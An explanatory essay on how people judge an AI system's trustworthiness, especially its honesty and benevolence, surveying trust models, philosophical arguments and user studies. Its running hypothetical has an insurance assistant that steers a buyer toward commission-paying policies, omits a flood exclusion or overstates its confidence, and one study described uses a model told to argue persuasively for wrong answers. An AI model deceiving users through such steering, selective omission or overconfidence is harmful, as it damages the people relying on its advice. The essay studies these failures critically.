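# How users judge an AI system's honesty and benevolence when information is scarce

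## What do people judge when they decide whether to trust an AI system?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when a bad answer would leave them worse off. Psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists study it largely by asking what people look for in a system before depending on it. They repeatedly find that people consider whether the system can do the task, behaves consistently, is honest, and serves the user's good. Ordinary use gives people some evidence of skill and consistency but much less of honesty and good will, so they tend to judge the last two by how the system talks and what they think of the company behind it.

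A woman might ask an AI assistant which of three home insurance policies to buy. The assistant picks one and gives reasons in clear, friendly prose. She cannot check the answer without reading three sets of exclusions and knowing how insurers apply them. She also doesn't know whether the company that develops the assistant earns a commission when she buys that policy. If the advice is bad, she may not find out for years, until a pipe bursts and the insurer refuses to pay.

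### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The insurance buyer fits this definition closely. She could lose her cover, she expects the assistant to pick a policy that will pay out, and she cannot supervise how it chooses.

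The definition also requires another party that the person perceives as acting with a will of its own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but on Mayer and colleagues' account the farmer does not trust the weather. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system could ever have a will of its own, but the definition depends on whether the buyer perceives it as having one.

The buyer takes no risk just by being willing to rely on the assistant. The risk begins when she pays the premium, because she is then relying on it. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about its motives. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) also distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and listed things that come between the two, such as workload and lack of time. Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person acts only if their trust in the other party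 is greater than the risk they see in the situation. So the buyer may trust the assistant and still ring a broker because the house is all she owns, or she may distrust it and buy the policy anyway because her old one lapses at midnight.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. Measuring only the revisions would have missed this difference in trust.

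*Measuring Trust Inside Organisations* (Dietz and Den Hartog, 2006) treats trustworthiness as a quality of the party that receives the trust, and trusting as something the other party does. Perceived trustworthiness is the buyer's estimate of that quality, and it can be too low or too high. She may suspect a scrupulous assistant, or feel at ease with one that steers her towards products that earn a commission. Two buyers with the same estimate may still differ in trust, because people vary in what Mayer and colleagues called propensity to trust, a fairly stable readiness to trust others that matters most when a person knows little about the other party.

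### The four qualities

Earlier writers had listed between one and ten qualities that make someone trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reviewed 23 sources and chose three qualities that recurred: ability, benevolence and integrity. They noted that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar set of intelligence, goodwill and character. Other scholars then argued for including predictability, and Dietz and Den Hartog added it as a fourth quality.

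**Ability** is the set of skills and competences that lets a party get results in a particular domain. Colleagues may trust an engineer with the analysis but not with an important customer, and an assistant that writes good code may know little about flood exclusions. Mayer and colleagues therefore pointed out that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "to do what?". Ability on its own can even work against the buyer. An assistant that understands all three policies perfectly could use that understanding to sell her whichever one earns its maker the most that morning, making false claims about the other two.

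**Predictability** is behaving consistently, so that past conduct is a guide to future conduct. An assistant that cannot interpret a policy document and tells everyone who asks that its maker's product is best for them is predictable, but it has none of the other qualities people judge. Mayer and colleagues discussed predictability mainly to argue that it does not amount to trust. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know exactly how he will react, so they keep bad news to themselves.

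The example shows that trust involves more than predictability. It leaves open whether people can trust a system without it, and Dietz and Den Hartog thought that a decision to trust might fail if any of the four qualities were missing. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) applied the four-part list to AI in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, and they treated predictability as reinforcing what a person thinks about the other three qualities. That reinforcement could mislead the buyer. If she asks five times and the assistant recommends the same policy each time, she may grow surer of its good faith, although an assistant influenced by a standing commission would also give the same answer each time.

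**Integrity**, in Mayer and colleagues' model, is the perception that a party keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that puts profit above everything else keeps to a principle, but it lacks integrity to someone who rejects that principle. Dietz and Den Hartog include honesty, fair treatment and the avoidance of hypocrisy among these principles.

Honesty is therefore part of integrity, and in an adviser it is the main part. An honest assistant says what it has grounds to believe, admits what it does not know, and avoids creating false impressions, even with true statements. Integrity also includes fairness. An assistant could tell everyone the truth and still treat people unfairly, for example by offering worse deals to buyers from poor districts and admitting it when they ask.

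An example of integrity without the other three qualities is hard to construct. An assistant might treat all its users alike and tell the buyer that it understands insurance poorly, that its pick changes from one attempt to the next, and that nobody designed it with her interests in mind. She could still predict that it would tell the truth. Dietz and Den Hartog allowed for such overlap by treating the four qualities as separable but probably interdependent.

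**Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusting person believes that the other party wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive", as Mayer and colleagues put it. It is a disposition towards a particular person. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. An assistant might have only this quality if a charity had built it purely to help people like the buyer, but it had a shaky grasp of the policies, gave inconsistent answers, and falsely assured her that she was fully covered to spare her worry. Such an assistant could do real damage despite its good intentions.

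Mayer and colleagues used a second kind of mentor to explain why benevolence matters even when an adviser is able and honest. This mentor has exceptional ability and known integrity but no attachment to the employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to this mentor, who might use the confession in whatever way helped the company most. The buyer faces the same choice if the assistant asks whether her cellar is damp. Trusting behaviour includes disclosing things as well as relying on advice, and an honest assistant that works for the insurer could answer her questions truthfully and still pass on what she said.

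Honesty and benevolence are connected through the motive to lie. Psychologists at Yale in the 1950s measured a speaker's trustworthiness by whether the speaker stood to gain from lying. Mayer and colleagues linked this to benevolence, reasoning that a party with more good will towards someone has less motive to deceive them. The commission in the insurance case bears on both qualities because it is a reason to favour one policy and to misdescribe the others.

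The importance of each quality may change over the course of a relationship. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties and by watching, and benevolence to matter more after the two parties have dealt with each other. People then revise their judgments based on outcomes. If the insurer pays the buyer's claim promptly, she will think better of the assistant, but she still has to decide whether the good result reflects its skill, its honesty or its concern for her.

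### From colleagues to machines

The 1995 model describes people in organisations. Engineers had a related problem with automation, because operators sometimes relied on it when they should have doubted it and sometimes rejected it when it would have helped. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See reviewed the research on such failures and replaced the model's personal qualities with three kinds of information about a machine, a scheme Lee had earlier developed with Neville Moray.

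Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals, and it corresponds to integrity. Purpose is why designers developed the automation and whether people use it as the designers intended, and it corresponds to benevolence. For the insurance assistant, a record of how its past picks turned out would be information about performance. Whether it compares exclusions or only sorts by price concerns process, and whether its maker meant it to advise or to sell concerns purpose.

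Lee and See held that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, reflected this idea in the term "intention benevolence", the degree of benevolence behind a technology's creation. They listed it with ability and process integrity as the qualities people judge in AI. To judge intention benevolence, a user asks why people developed the system, including whether they meant it to serve users' values and respect privacy. Liao and Sundar also wanted to separate trust in the AI model from trust in the company that produces it, but this is hard to do for intention benevolence because the intention belongs to the company.

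| Quality | Between people | In automation | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skills within a domain | Performance: what it does | Ability: what the model can do |
| Predictability | Consistent, regular conduct | Mostly part of performance | No separate place |
| Integrity, including honesty | Keeping to acceptable principles | Process: how it works | Process integrity: whether its workings suit the user's goal |
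| Benevolence | Wanting the other person's good | Purpose: why designers developed it | Intention benevolence: the aim behind its creation |

Honesty translates badly. An autopilot makes few claims, so soundness of process can stand in for integrity with little loss. But a system that talks can work soundly and still speak dishonestly. The assistant might rank the three policies correctly, then recommend the worst and tell the buyer that nothing better exists. When Lee and See sorted the terms of earlier studies into their own scheme, they split honesty, putting sincerity under process and the motive to lie under purpose. They also classified predictability inconsistently, counting it as performance in their text but filing one older study's "predictability" under process.

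More recent work restores honesty by splitting trust in two. *When does competence matter* (2023) distinguishes competence, which concerns whether a party can deliver, from character, which concerns whether it intends to. Everett and colleagues describe a similar division for AI between performance trust, the belief that a system is capable and dependable, and moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. A system can be capable but deceptive, or well-meaning but unreliable. Everett and colleagues note that sincerity mattered less for early algorithms and matters more now that chatbots have a reputation for telling users false things.

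Whether performance or morality matters more for trust depends on the AI system. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint covering 20 systems, in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

People sometimes start with faith in a system rather than with its performance. Between people, trust often begins with what the other person does and slowly develops into faith in their motives. Lee and See report an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray in which faith was important to operators' trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators had a written description of what the automation was for. A welcome screen that introduces an assistant as an independent adviser could plausibly lead the insurance buyer to start with faith too.

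### How a person gets from the system to a judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) draws on personality psychology to explain how people judge whether a system has the qualities that would make it trustworthy. Someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes can hear the talk and see the clothes, but has to infer that the person is an extravert. The paper's trustworthiness assessment model treats a system's actual trustworthiness the same way. It is real but can't be observed directly, so people estimate it from cues, which are observable signs such as a reported accuracy score, an explanation, a company's logo or the look of the interface.

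Actual trustworthiness differs between people, partly because they want different things. An assistant that always finds the lowest premium may suit one insurance buyer but let down another who lives beside a river and needs flood cover. Schlicker and colleagues compare a person's standards to a checklist. Actual trustworthiness is how someone with perfect knowledge would fill it in, and perceived trustworthiness is how the person fills it in, with some boxes ticked, some crossed and some left empty. Actual trustworthiness can also differ between people with the same standard. In one of their examples, a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require a system to recognise melanoma with 90 per cent accuracy. The system is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin, so it meets only the first patient's standard.

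The estimate is accurate when the two filled-in lists match, and the model makes this depend on four conditions. Two of them concern the system's side:

- *Relevance*: the cue must really go with the quality. Results on the task itself are a relevant cue to ability. The popularity of a brand is a weak one, and a humanlike manner may be no cue at all, since a designer can give it to any system whatever its capabilities.
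- *Availability*: the person must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the training data would reveal a good deal about a system, but users often have no access to it.

The remaining two concern the person:

- *Detection*: the person must notice the cue. Time pressure, mood or a faint link at the bottom of a page can prevent it.
- *Utilisation*: the person must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Lay people, for instance, seem to give a handful of their own experiences with a system more weight than the results of large-scale tests, and errors that come early count for more than errors that come late.

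The insurance buyer can fail at any of these points. The commission is a relevant cue to whose interest the assistant serves, but if the maker keeps it secret, she can't discover it, however careful she is. If the maker discloses it in the terms of service, the cue is available, but she will probably never see it. If she does read that the company "may receive compensation from partners", she could take this as a warning about the recommendation, which would lower her trust, or as a sign that the company is candid, which would raise it. She notices the assistant's friendly tone without any effort, and she may well count it in the assistant's favour.

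The reasons the assistant gives for its choice could be good evidence of its ability if the buyer were able to assess them. Liao and Sundar describe a rule of thumb by which people associate explainability with ability, without considering what the explanation contains. They expect people to rely on such rules when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the evidence, and the buyer came to the assistant because she lacked the knowledge.

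Schlicker and colleagues offer a conceptual model and report no experiment of their own. Much of the research they cite on how people misread cues concerns accuracy, where a tester can compare users' estimates with a measured score. No comparable score exists for benevolence, and the model cannot provide one. The model does allow for a person who does not know. For example, the buyer may tick the box for clear explanations, hesitate before ticking the one for knowledge of insurance, and leave the one for whether the assistant is working for her blank.

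## Can an AI system itself be honest or benevolent?

The insurance buyer has no evidence about whether the assistant is working for her, so she may leave that box blank. Many philosophers would tell her to remove the box, because they think a machine has no good will and anyone who trusts one has mistaken it for a different sort of thing. Everett and colleagues quote some blunt versions of this view, including that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense" and that "people trust people, not technology".

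### The category-error argument

A category error is the mistake of describing one kind of thing in terms that fit only another kind, as when someone asks what colour a number is. The argument that trusting a machine is such an error has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trusting someone involves more than relying on them.
2. What trust adds is an expectation about the other party's motives or commitments.
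3. Machines have no motives and make no commitments.
4. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that people rely on a chair to hold them, but many philosophers would not call this trust. The difference between trust and reliance shows in how people react when things go wrong. If a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the shelf the way they might by a friend who broke a promise.

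On Annette Baier's account, to trust someone is to rely on them to take care of something out of good will towards you, not from fear or by accident. A person who counts on a selfish man to act selfishly relies on him, perhaps with complete confidence, but does not trust him. Katherine Hawley thought the difference between trust and reliance depended on commitments, not motives. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat what is left. You rely on him, but he has promised you nothing. If the two of you ate together regularly, and he described tomorrow's lunch while you said how much you were looking forward to it, you could reasonably expect an apology if he came without any.

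The insurance assistant seems to fail on both accounts, since it has no good will toward the buyer and cannot make commitments. Hawley defined distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If the assistant can't have commitments, then a buyer who suspects it of pushing its maker's policy does not distrust it either, by this definition.

One reply to the argument is that some trust involves only reliance and prediction. Paul Faulkner distinguished predictive trust from affective trust. In predictive trust, a person relies on someone to do something and believes they will do it. In affective trust, the person also thinks that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. Only affective trust can end in betrayal. The buyer can have predictive trust in her assistant without being mistaken about what it is. But predictive trust requires no view of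 the assistant's motives, so it leaves open whether a machine could be honest or benevolent.

The premise that machines have no motives is also open to question. Karen Jones, who shared Baier's emphasis on good will, held that people can trust only things with wills, but she counted firms and government bodies among them and allowed for agents "natural or artificial". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) treats whether users are right to attribute mental states to AI systems as one of the central unsettled questions of cognitive science. Even if they are right, Baier would also require good will towards the user, which a system with aims of its own could lack.

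### Trustworthiness without good will

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the premise that trust must be about motives or commitments. They argue that people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer could be yes or no even if the car has no psychology. An account that makes trustworthiness depend on good will cannot explain this.

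Hawley's account looks easier to extend to machines, because a machine's design could be said to give it commitments. Simion and Kelp reply with the example of a cancer-detecting AI designed to crash whenever it encounters a simple, common tumour. It does what its design requires, but nobody should trust it. They also imagine a self-driving car that never takes on a commitment to drive anyone anywhere. It breaks no commitments, so Hawley would have to call it trustworthy.

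Their own proposal is that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. Part of a function comes from the designer's intentions. Another part, which they call etiological, comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, still exist partly because people benefited from their cutting in the past. When the two parts conflict, the history of success takes priority. The crashing cancer detector is therefore untrustworthy, because such systems continue to exist because they find tumours.

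Simion and Kelp treat telling people things in the same way. The practice survives because it has given listeners knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers say things they do not know to be true. Simion and Kelp do not apply this to chatbots, but the extension is natural. An assistant that takes over some of this telling could inherit the obligation that goes with it, which would be something like a duty of honesty that does not depend on having a conscience.

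Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, objects that the account works for systems whose function is to represent something accurately, such as a tumour detector, but has problems with other systems. For example, the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. If every function creates obligations that matter for trustworthiness, a recommender that keeps people watching by showing them conspiracy videos could be maximally trustworthy. If only representational functions count, the recommender fails, as Carter thinks it should, but so does AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs, even though there is no good reason to consider it untrustworthy. Carter also classed the ChatGPT of early 2023 as a system without a representational function, because its training favoured fluent conversation over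 accuracy when the two conflicted.

The problem seems to be whose benefit counts. A knife benefits its user, but a recommender also benefits the company that sells the advertising, and an assistant on commission benefits whoever collects the commission. These systems may therefore continue to exist mainly for the benefit of someone other than the user. Simion and Kelp could answer that only benefits to the user create the relevant obligations. But that would build a requirement of benevolence into an account that was meant to explain why trustworthy systems have such qualities.

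### Should people use the word at all?

Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, suggest that these discussions somewhat miss the point, because people trust AI anyway and "we should probably help them". Marsh develops the thought in a textbook chapter, *The Elephant in the Room*, using experiments that Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves ran in the 1990s. People worked with a computer and then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who switched computers gave more varied and more negative ratings, as if the others had not wanted to criticise the computer directly, even though they all knew it was a machine.

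For Marsh, helping people means building systems that deserve trust, such as ones that don't steal their information or flag students as cheats because of their skin colour. He has less hope for transparency, because he argues that the better a person can see and predict what a system will do, the less they need to trust it.

Many people speak of trusting AI, but Pepijn Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that they should stop applying the word "trust" to it. Drawing on Jones and Thomas Simpson, he argues that trust exists to help people overcome their vulnerability, and that it can do so only if the trusted party can respond to being trusted. A babysitter who knows that the parents are depending on her, for example, has a reason to take more care. Al argues that it makes sense to trust animals and institutions because they can respond too, but that narrow AI systems, which are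 built for a limited range of tasks, cannot. He concludes that people should trust those who can respond to trust and whom they can hold responsible.

His argument has lost some force as assistants have become less narrow. If the buyer types that the house is all she owns, an assistant may go through the exclusions more carefully, which looks at least a little like responding to her dependence. Responsibility is a harder problem, because she can't make the assistant pay for a burst pipe. Everett and colleagues report a worry that calling AI trustworthy moves responsibility from developers to their systems. Marsh's chapter gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and homophobic messages after its release on Twitter in 2016. Marsh writes that there was really nobody to blame, since Tay's experiences on Twitter had made it a different system from the one Microsoft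 released. But Microsoft chose to release a system that would change with its experiences, so this conclusion understates the company's responsibility.

### Honesty and benevolence without a mind

People could stop using the word "trust" and still want to know whether an AI assistant will deceive them or serve someone else at their expense. To ask this without assuming the assistant has a mind, they need definitions of honesty and benevolence based on things an engineer could in principle examine, such as what the system says, what happens inside it and how its behavior changes with circumstances.

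The obvious way to define honesty for an AI system is as a match between what it says and what it internally represents. A language model processes text as large arrays of numbers, and patterns in those numbers can carry information, such as the fact that an insurance policy excludes flood damage. We can reasonably say that the model represents the exclusion if it also uses this information, for example to calculate correctly that the payout for a flooded cellar would be zero. If it then tells the buyer that her cellar is covered for flooding, it is being dishonest by this definition, whether or not it experiences anything.

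Benevolence could be a stable tendency to serve the user's interest when it conflicts with someone else's. The conflict matters because when the best insurance policy for the buyer also pays the highest commission, a benevolent assistant and one that pursues commissions will recommend the same policy. An engineer could tell them apart by moving the commission to another policy and checking whether the recommendation changes. The definition also supports the conclusion Carter wanted, that the YouTube recommender is not benevolent, since he describes it as favouring the video that keeps people watching over the one that suits them better. This tendency belongs to the system, whereas Liao and Sundar's intention benevolence belongs to the people who made it. A charity with good intentions could still train its assistant on sales brochures and produce one that puts sales ahead of the user's interest.

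Suppose the assistant learned from last year's policy documents, and the insurer has since excluded burst pipes. The assistant represents burst pipes as covered and tells the buyer so. The matching definition counts it as honest and treats the error as a failure of ability. The assistant may also be benevolent, if it would have recommended the same policy regardless of which policy paid a commission. Simion and Kelp's norm is stricter. The assistant told the buyer something it did not know, so under this norm its assertion malfunctioned even though there was no deception.

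The case would become one of dishonesty if the assistant internally represented cover as about as likely as not but told the buyer flatly that she was covered. It would be overstating its confidence, even if the insurer later paid.

An assistant can also be accurate but selective. For example, a buyer mentions that she lives beside a river. The assistant tells her that a policy has the lowest premium, that the insurer pays most claims within a week and that most customers renew, but it leaves out the flood exclusion. Each statement is true, and the assistant represents it as true. If honesty only requires each sentence to match what the system represents as true, the assistant is honest, even though the buyer comes away believing that she has flood cover. To count the omission as dishonest, honesty must also depend on whether the belief the whole answer is likely to produce matches what the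 system represents. That requires the system to represent something about its listener as well as about insurance.

Every short answer leaves something out, so whether the selective assistant is benevolent depends on why it omits what it does. An assistant that leaves the exclusions out of every policy because the buyer asked for three sentences shows poor judgement. It fails the test of benevolence if it omits them only from the policies that pay a commission, even if everything it says is true.

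The definition of benevolence needs limits. An assistant that helped the buyer claim for a burglary that never happened would be serving her interest against the insurer's, and most people don't want that in an adviser. Somebody also has to decide whether her interest is what she asks for or what she would want if she knew more. A follower of Baier would object that even a stable tendency is not good will. The objection has some force, because part of the value of a friend's good will is that we can expect it to hold in situations nobody has thought of, whereas a tendency that engineers have measured with insurance commissions might disappear when the subject is medicine. A functional definition can at best require the same tendency across many different conflicts.

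### What users assume

Most users have no such definitions, but they do have assumptions about what sort of thing they are talking to. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint in which participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. Treating an AI as a moral agent is enough for this sort of trust to arise, even if it isn't one.

How far they do so may affect whose motives they worry about. Vanneste and Puranam, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, propose a model in which the main variable is how much agency people see in an AI system, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act. Vanneste and Puranam observe that research on trust between people takes agency for granted, while research on technology often speaks of "confidence", which does not require any. Modern AI falls somewhere between the two,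 and they expect perceived agency to affect trust through three routes:

- *Capability*: people think a more agentic system is more capable, which raises their trust in it.
- *Attention*: people give more weight to the qualities of the system, including its apparent benevolence, and less to those of its designer.
- *Betrayal*: people expect a failure to hurt more when the system seems to have acted on its own account, which lowers their willingness to trust it.

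Because the routes can affect trust in opposite ways, making a system seem more agentic could raise or lower it. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, a summary for general readers, the researchers explain the shift of attention with a comparison: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." In the insurance case, the commission is one of the strings. A buyer who sees the assistant as a sorting tool may wonder who set it up and why. If she sees it as an adviser, she is more likely to ask whether it seems to care about her. The model is a set of propositions, though, and testing it requires evidence about how much agency people actually see in AI systems.

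Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, surveyed 975 people in the United States. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities, drawn from 14 AI systems and 12 other things ranging from a plate to an adult human. They rated each entity's agency and capacity for experience on scales from 0 to 100. The agency questions covered planning and self-control, and the experience questions covered pain and pleasure. Participants also rated each entity's moral agency, based on how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

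Participants saw modest agency and almost no experience in the AI systems. Average agency ratings ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. An adult human averaged 94. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Ratings of moral agency were higher and varied more, from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla with its self-driving software. On this measure, the Tesla was level with a chimpanzee and ChatGPT with a cat.

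Participants gave Cicero the highest agency rating of any AI system but relatively little moral agency, which suggests that people don't always hold the cleverest systems to the highest moral standards. Cicero's description mentioned that it could use "deceptive strategies", but perhaps participants did not see deception in a board game as a moral matter. They also gave every AI system much less moral agency than a corporation, so people who see some responsibility in a machine may still see more in a company. The description of ChatGPT covered only conversation and answering questions, and people may see more planning in assistants that carry out long tasks.

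Even a short video can change these perceptions. Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion framing changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*).

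Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether such beliefs are associated with taking a system's advice. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental states. The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the people receiving it were. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, these people switched in 58 per cent of cases.

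People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, such as memory and reasoning, took its advice more often, which fits the capability route in Vanneste and Puranam's model. People who attributed more capacity for experience to it, such as feeling happiness or guilt, took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional machine may seem volatile or biased, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. The results are correlational, so they do not show that either belief affected whether people took the advice.

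People's reported trust did not always match their behaviour. A majority (57 per cent) thought there was at least some chance that ChatGPT was conscious, and those who rated it as more conscious also reported more general trust in its advice. But they were no more likely to follow its advice in the quiz, and the results were strong evidence against a positive link between consciousness ratings and following advice. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that seeing ChatGPT as conscious makes people more willing to rely on it.

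The quiz could not test the betrayal route, because ChatGPT had no incentive to mislead anyone about the population of Colombia. Participants only had to judge whether it could give the right answer. The insurance buyer also has to consider whether it would give her the right answer if it could.

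## How do people judge ability and predictability?

Users can tell whether an assistant is able to give the right answer if they have something to check the answer against. A programmer who asks an assistant to fix a bug can run the program to see whether the bug is still there, but someone who asks for help buying insurance has no similar test.

### The feedback loop

People learn about a system's ability by repeatedly setting it tasks, comparing the output with something they know or can find out, and raising or lowering their estimate. With code or arithmetic, each round can take less than a minute, because a mistake shows up when the program crashes or a calculator gives a different total.

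Users often can't compare an AI system's advice with the outcome until much later, if ever. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice take time to appear and depend on many other things. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the assistant's interview tips were to blame, and a patient who follows its medical advice and recovers might have recovered anyway. Legal advice about a contract goes untested unless somebody disputes the contract. Some questions about history, politics and relationships never get a settled answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to notice mistakes.

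Jones and colleagues tested how much the comparison matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for particular answers. In the first four discussions, its answers were all right, half right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often participants adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

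When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the consistently right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. The wrong assistant was trying to persuade people, so its errors may have been more convincing than ordinary ones. But even four conversations on questions they had felt sure about did not measurably protect the participants who received no feedback.

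Feedback did not fully protect participants either. In the first experiment, each participant felt unsure about the fifth question, and 61 per cent still followed an assistant they had just seen get the first four wrong. They could tell from the correct answers that it was often wrong, but not whether its errors were accidental or deliberate.

### Do people trust systems more on tasks they can check?

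*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, July 2025) reports a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviews with four of them. One interviewee, a computer science undergraduate, trusted ChatGPT with debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Another at first trusted it to gather information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

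The students rated their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks on a five-point scale. Summarising (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01) were rated highest, and entertainment (2.22) and finding sources (2.19) lowest. Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that trust depends on how easily people can verify the output, but the ratings only partly support this. An explanation is harder to check than code, yet students trusted ChatGPT about equally with both. References are easy to check, and students may have rated finding sources low because they had checked ChatGPT's references and found them unreliable.

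Students trusted ChatGPT least with references, but of the 11 tasks, their trust in it for this one correlated most strongly with their overall trust. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bouyzourn and Birch suspect automation bias, a tendency to over-rely on a system that seems competent, since students may have mistaken confident citations for accurate ones. Alternatively, distrust of the references may have been so common that only students inclined to trust ChatGPT with anything still trusted it with these. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and the correlation is modest. Students' general view of ChatGPT's expertise correlated much more strongly with their overall trust, at 0.55.

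Predictability correlated with overall trust (0.29), but it added almost nothing to predictions of trust once the researchers accounted for expertise and five other qualities. People who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less (3.43 versus 2.85). Good experiences may have built that trust, or people who already trusted it may have used it more.

### What 20 correct answers are worth

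Suppose a user doesn't know whether an assistant is a good one, right 95 per cent of the time, or a mediocre one, right 80 per cent of the time. The user starts at even odds, checks 20 answers and finds that all of them are right. A good system has about a 36 per cent chance of producing such a run (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), and a mediocre one has a chance of about 1.2 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these chances:

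(0.95 ÷ 0.80)^20 ≈ 31

The odds are now about 31 to 1 that the assistant is the good one, which is a probability of 97 per cent.

Errors count for more than successes here. A mediocre system is four times as likely as a good one to get any given question wrong, so one error cancels out about eight correct answers. The odds that the system is good rather than mediocre drop to 6.5 to 1 with 19 right and one wrong, and to 1.4 to 1 with 18 right and two wrong.

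Systems also become harder to tell apart as they improve. To reach the same 31 to 1 ratio between a system that is right 99 per cent of the time and one that is right 97 per cent, the user would need about 170 correct answers in a row.

The calculation assumes that the user recognises every error. If the user misses half of them, the good system will seem right 97.5 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 90 per cent. Twenty answers that all look right then give odds of only 5 to 1. A user who can't recognise any errors learns nothing from reading more answers. The calculation also assumes that the 20 answers resemble the next question and come from the same system, and neither is guaranteed.

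### How far people move after a success or an error

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. Participants worked with a simulated assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time on these tasks. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

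How far a belief should move depends on how firmly the person holds it. Someone might give the assistant a 70 per cent chance of being right, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten of its answers. After one error, their estimate should drop to about 64 per cent. Biswas and colleagues estimated this firmness by asking people in advance how a single right or wrong answer would change their minds. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so this person's estimate would have dropped only to about 67 per cent.

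The average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67 per cent of the estimates had not changed. Those that did change moved, on average, nearly as far as the evidence warranted. People may have ignored most of the evidence and responded properly to the rest, or they may have made small changes of mind that they didn't bother to record.

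When people update their estimates slowly, their initial estimates matter for longer. Before seeing the assistant do anything, participants estimated its accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point measure of readiness to trust automation.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each of 577 Americans first saw the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They then placed their bids, knowing they would earn $0.50 if the tool drew the diagram they needed. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

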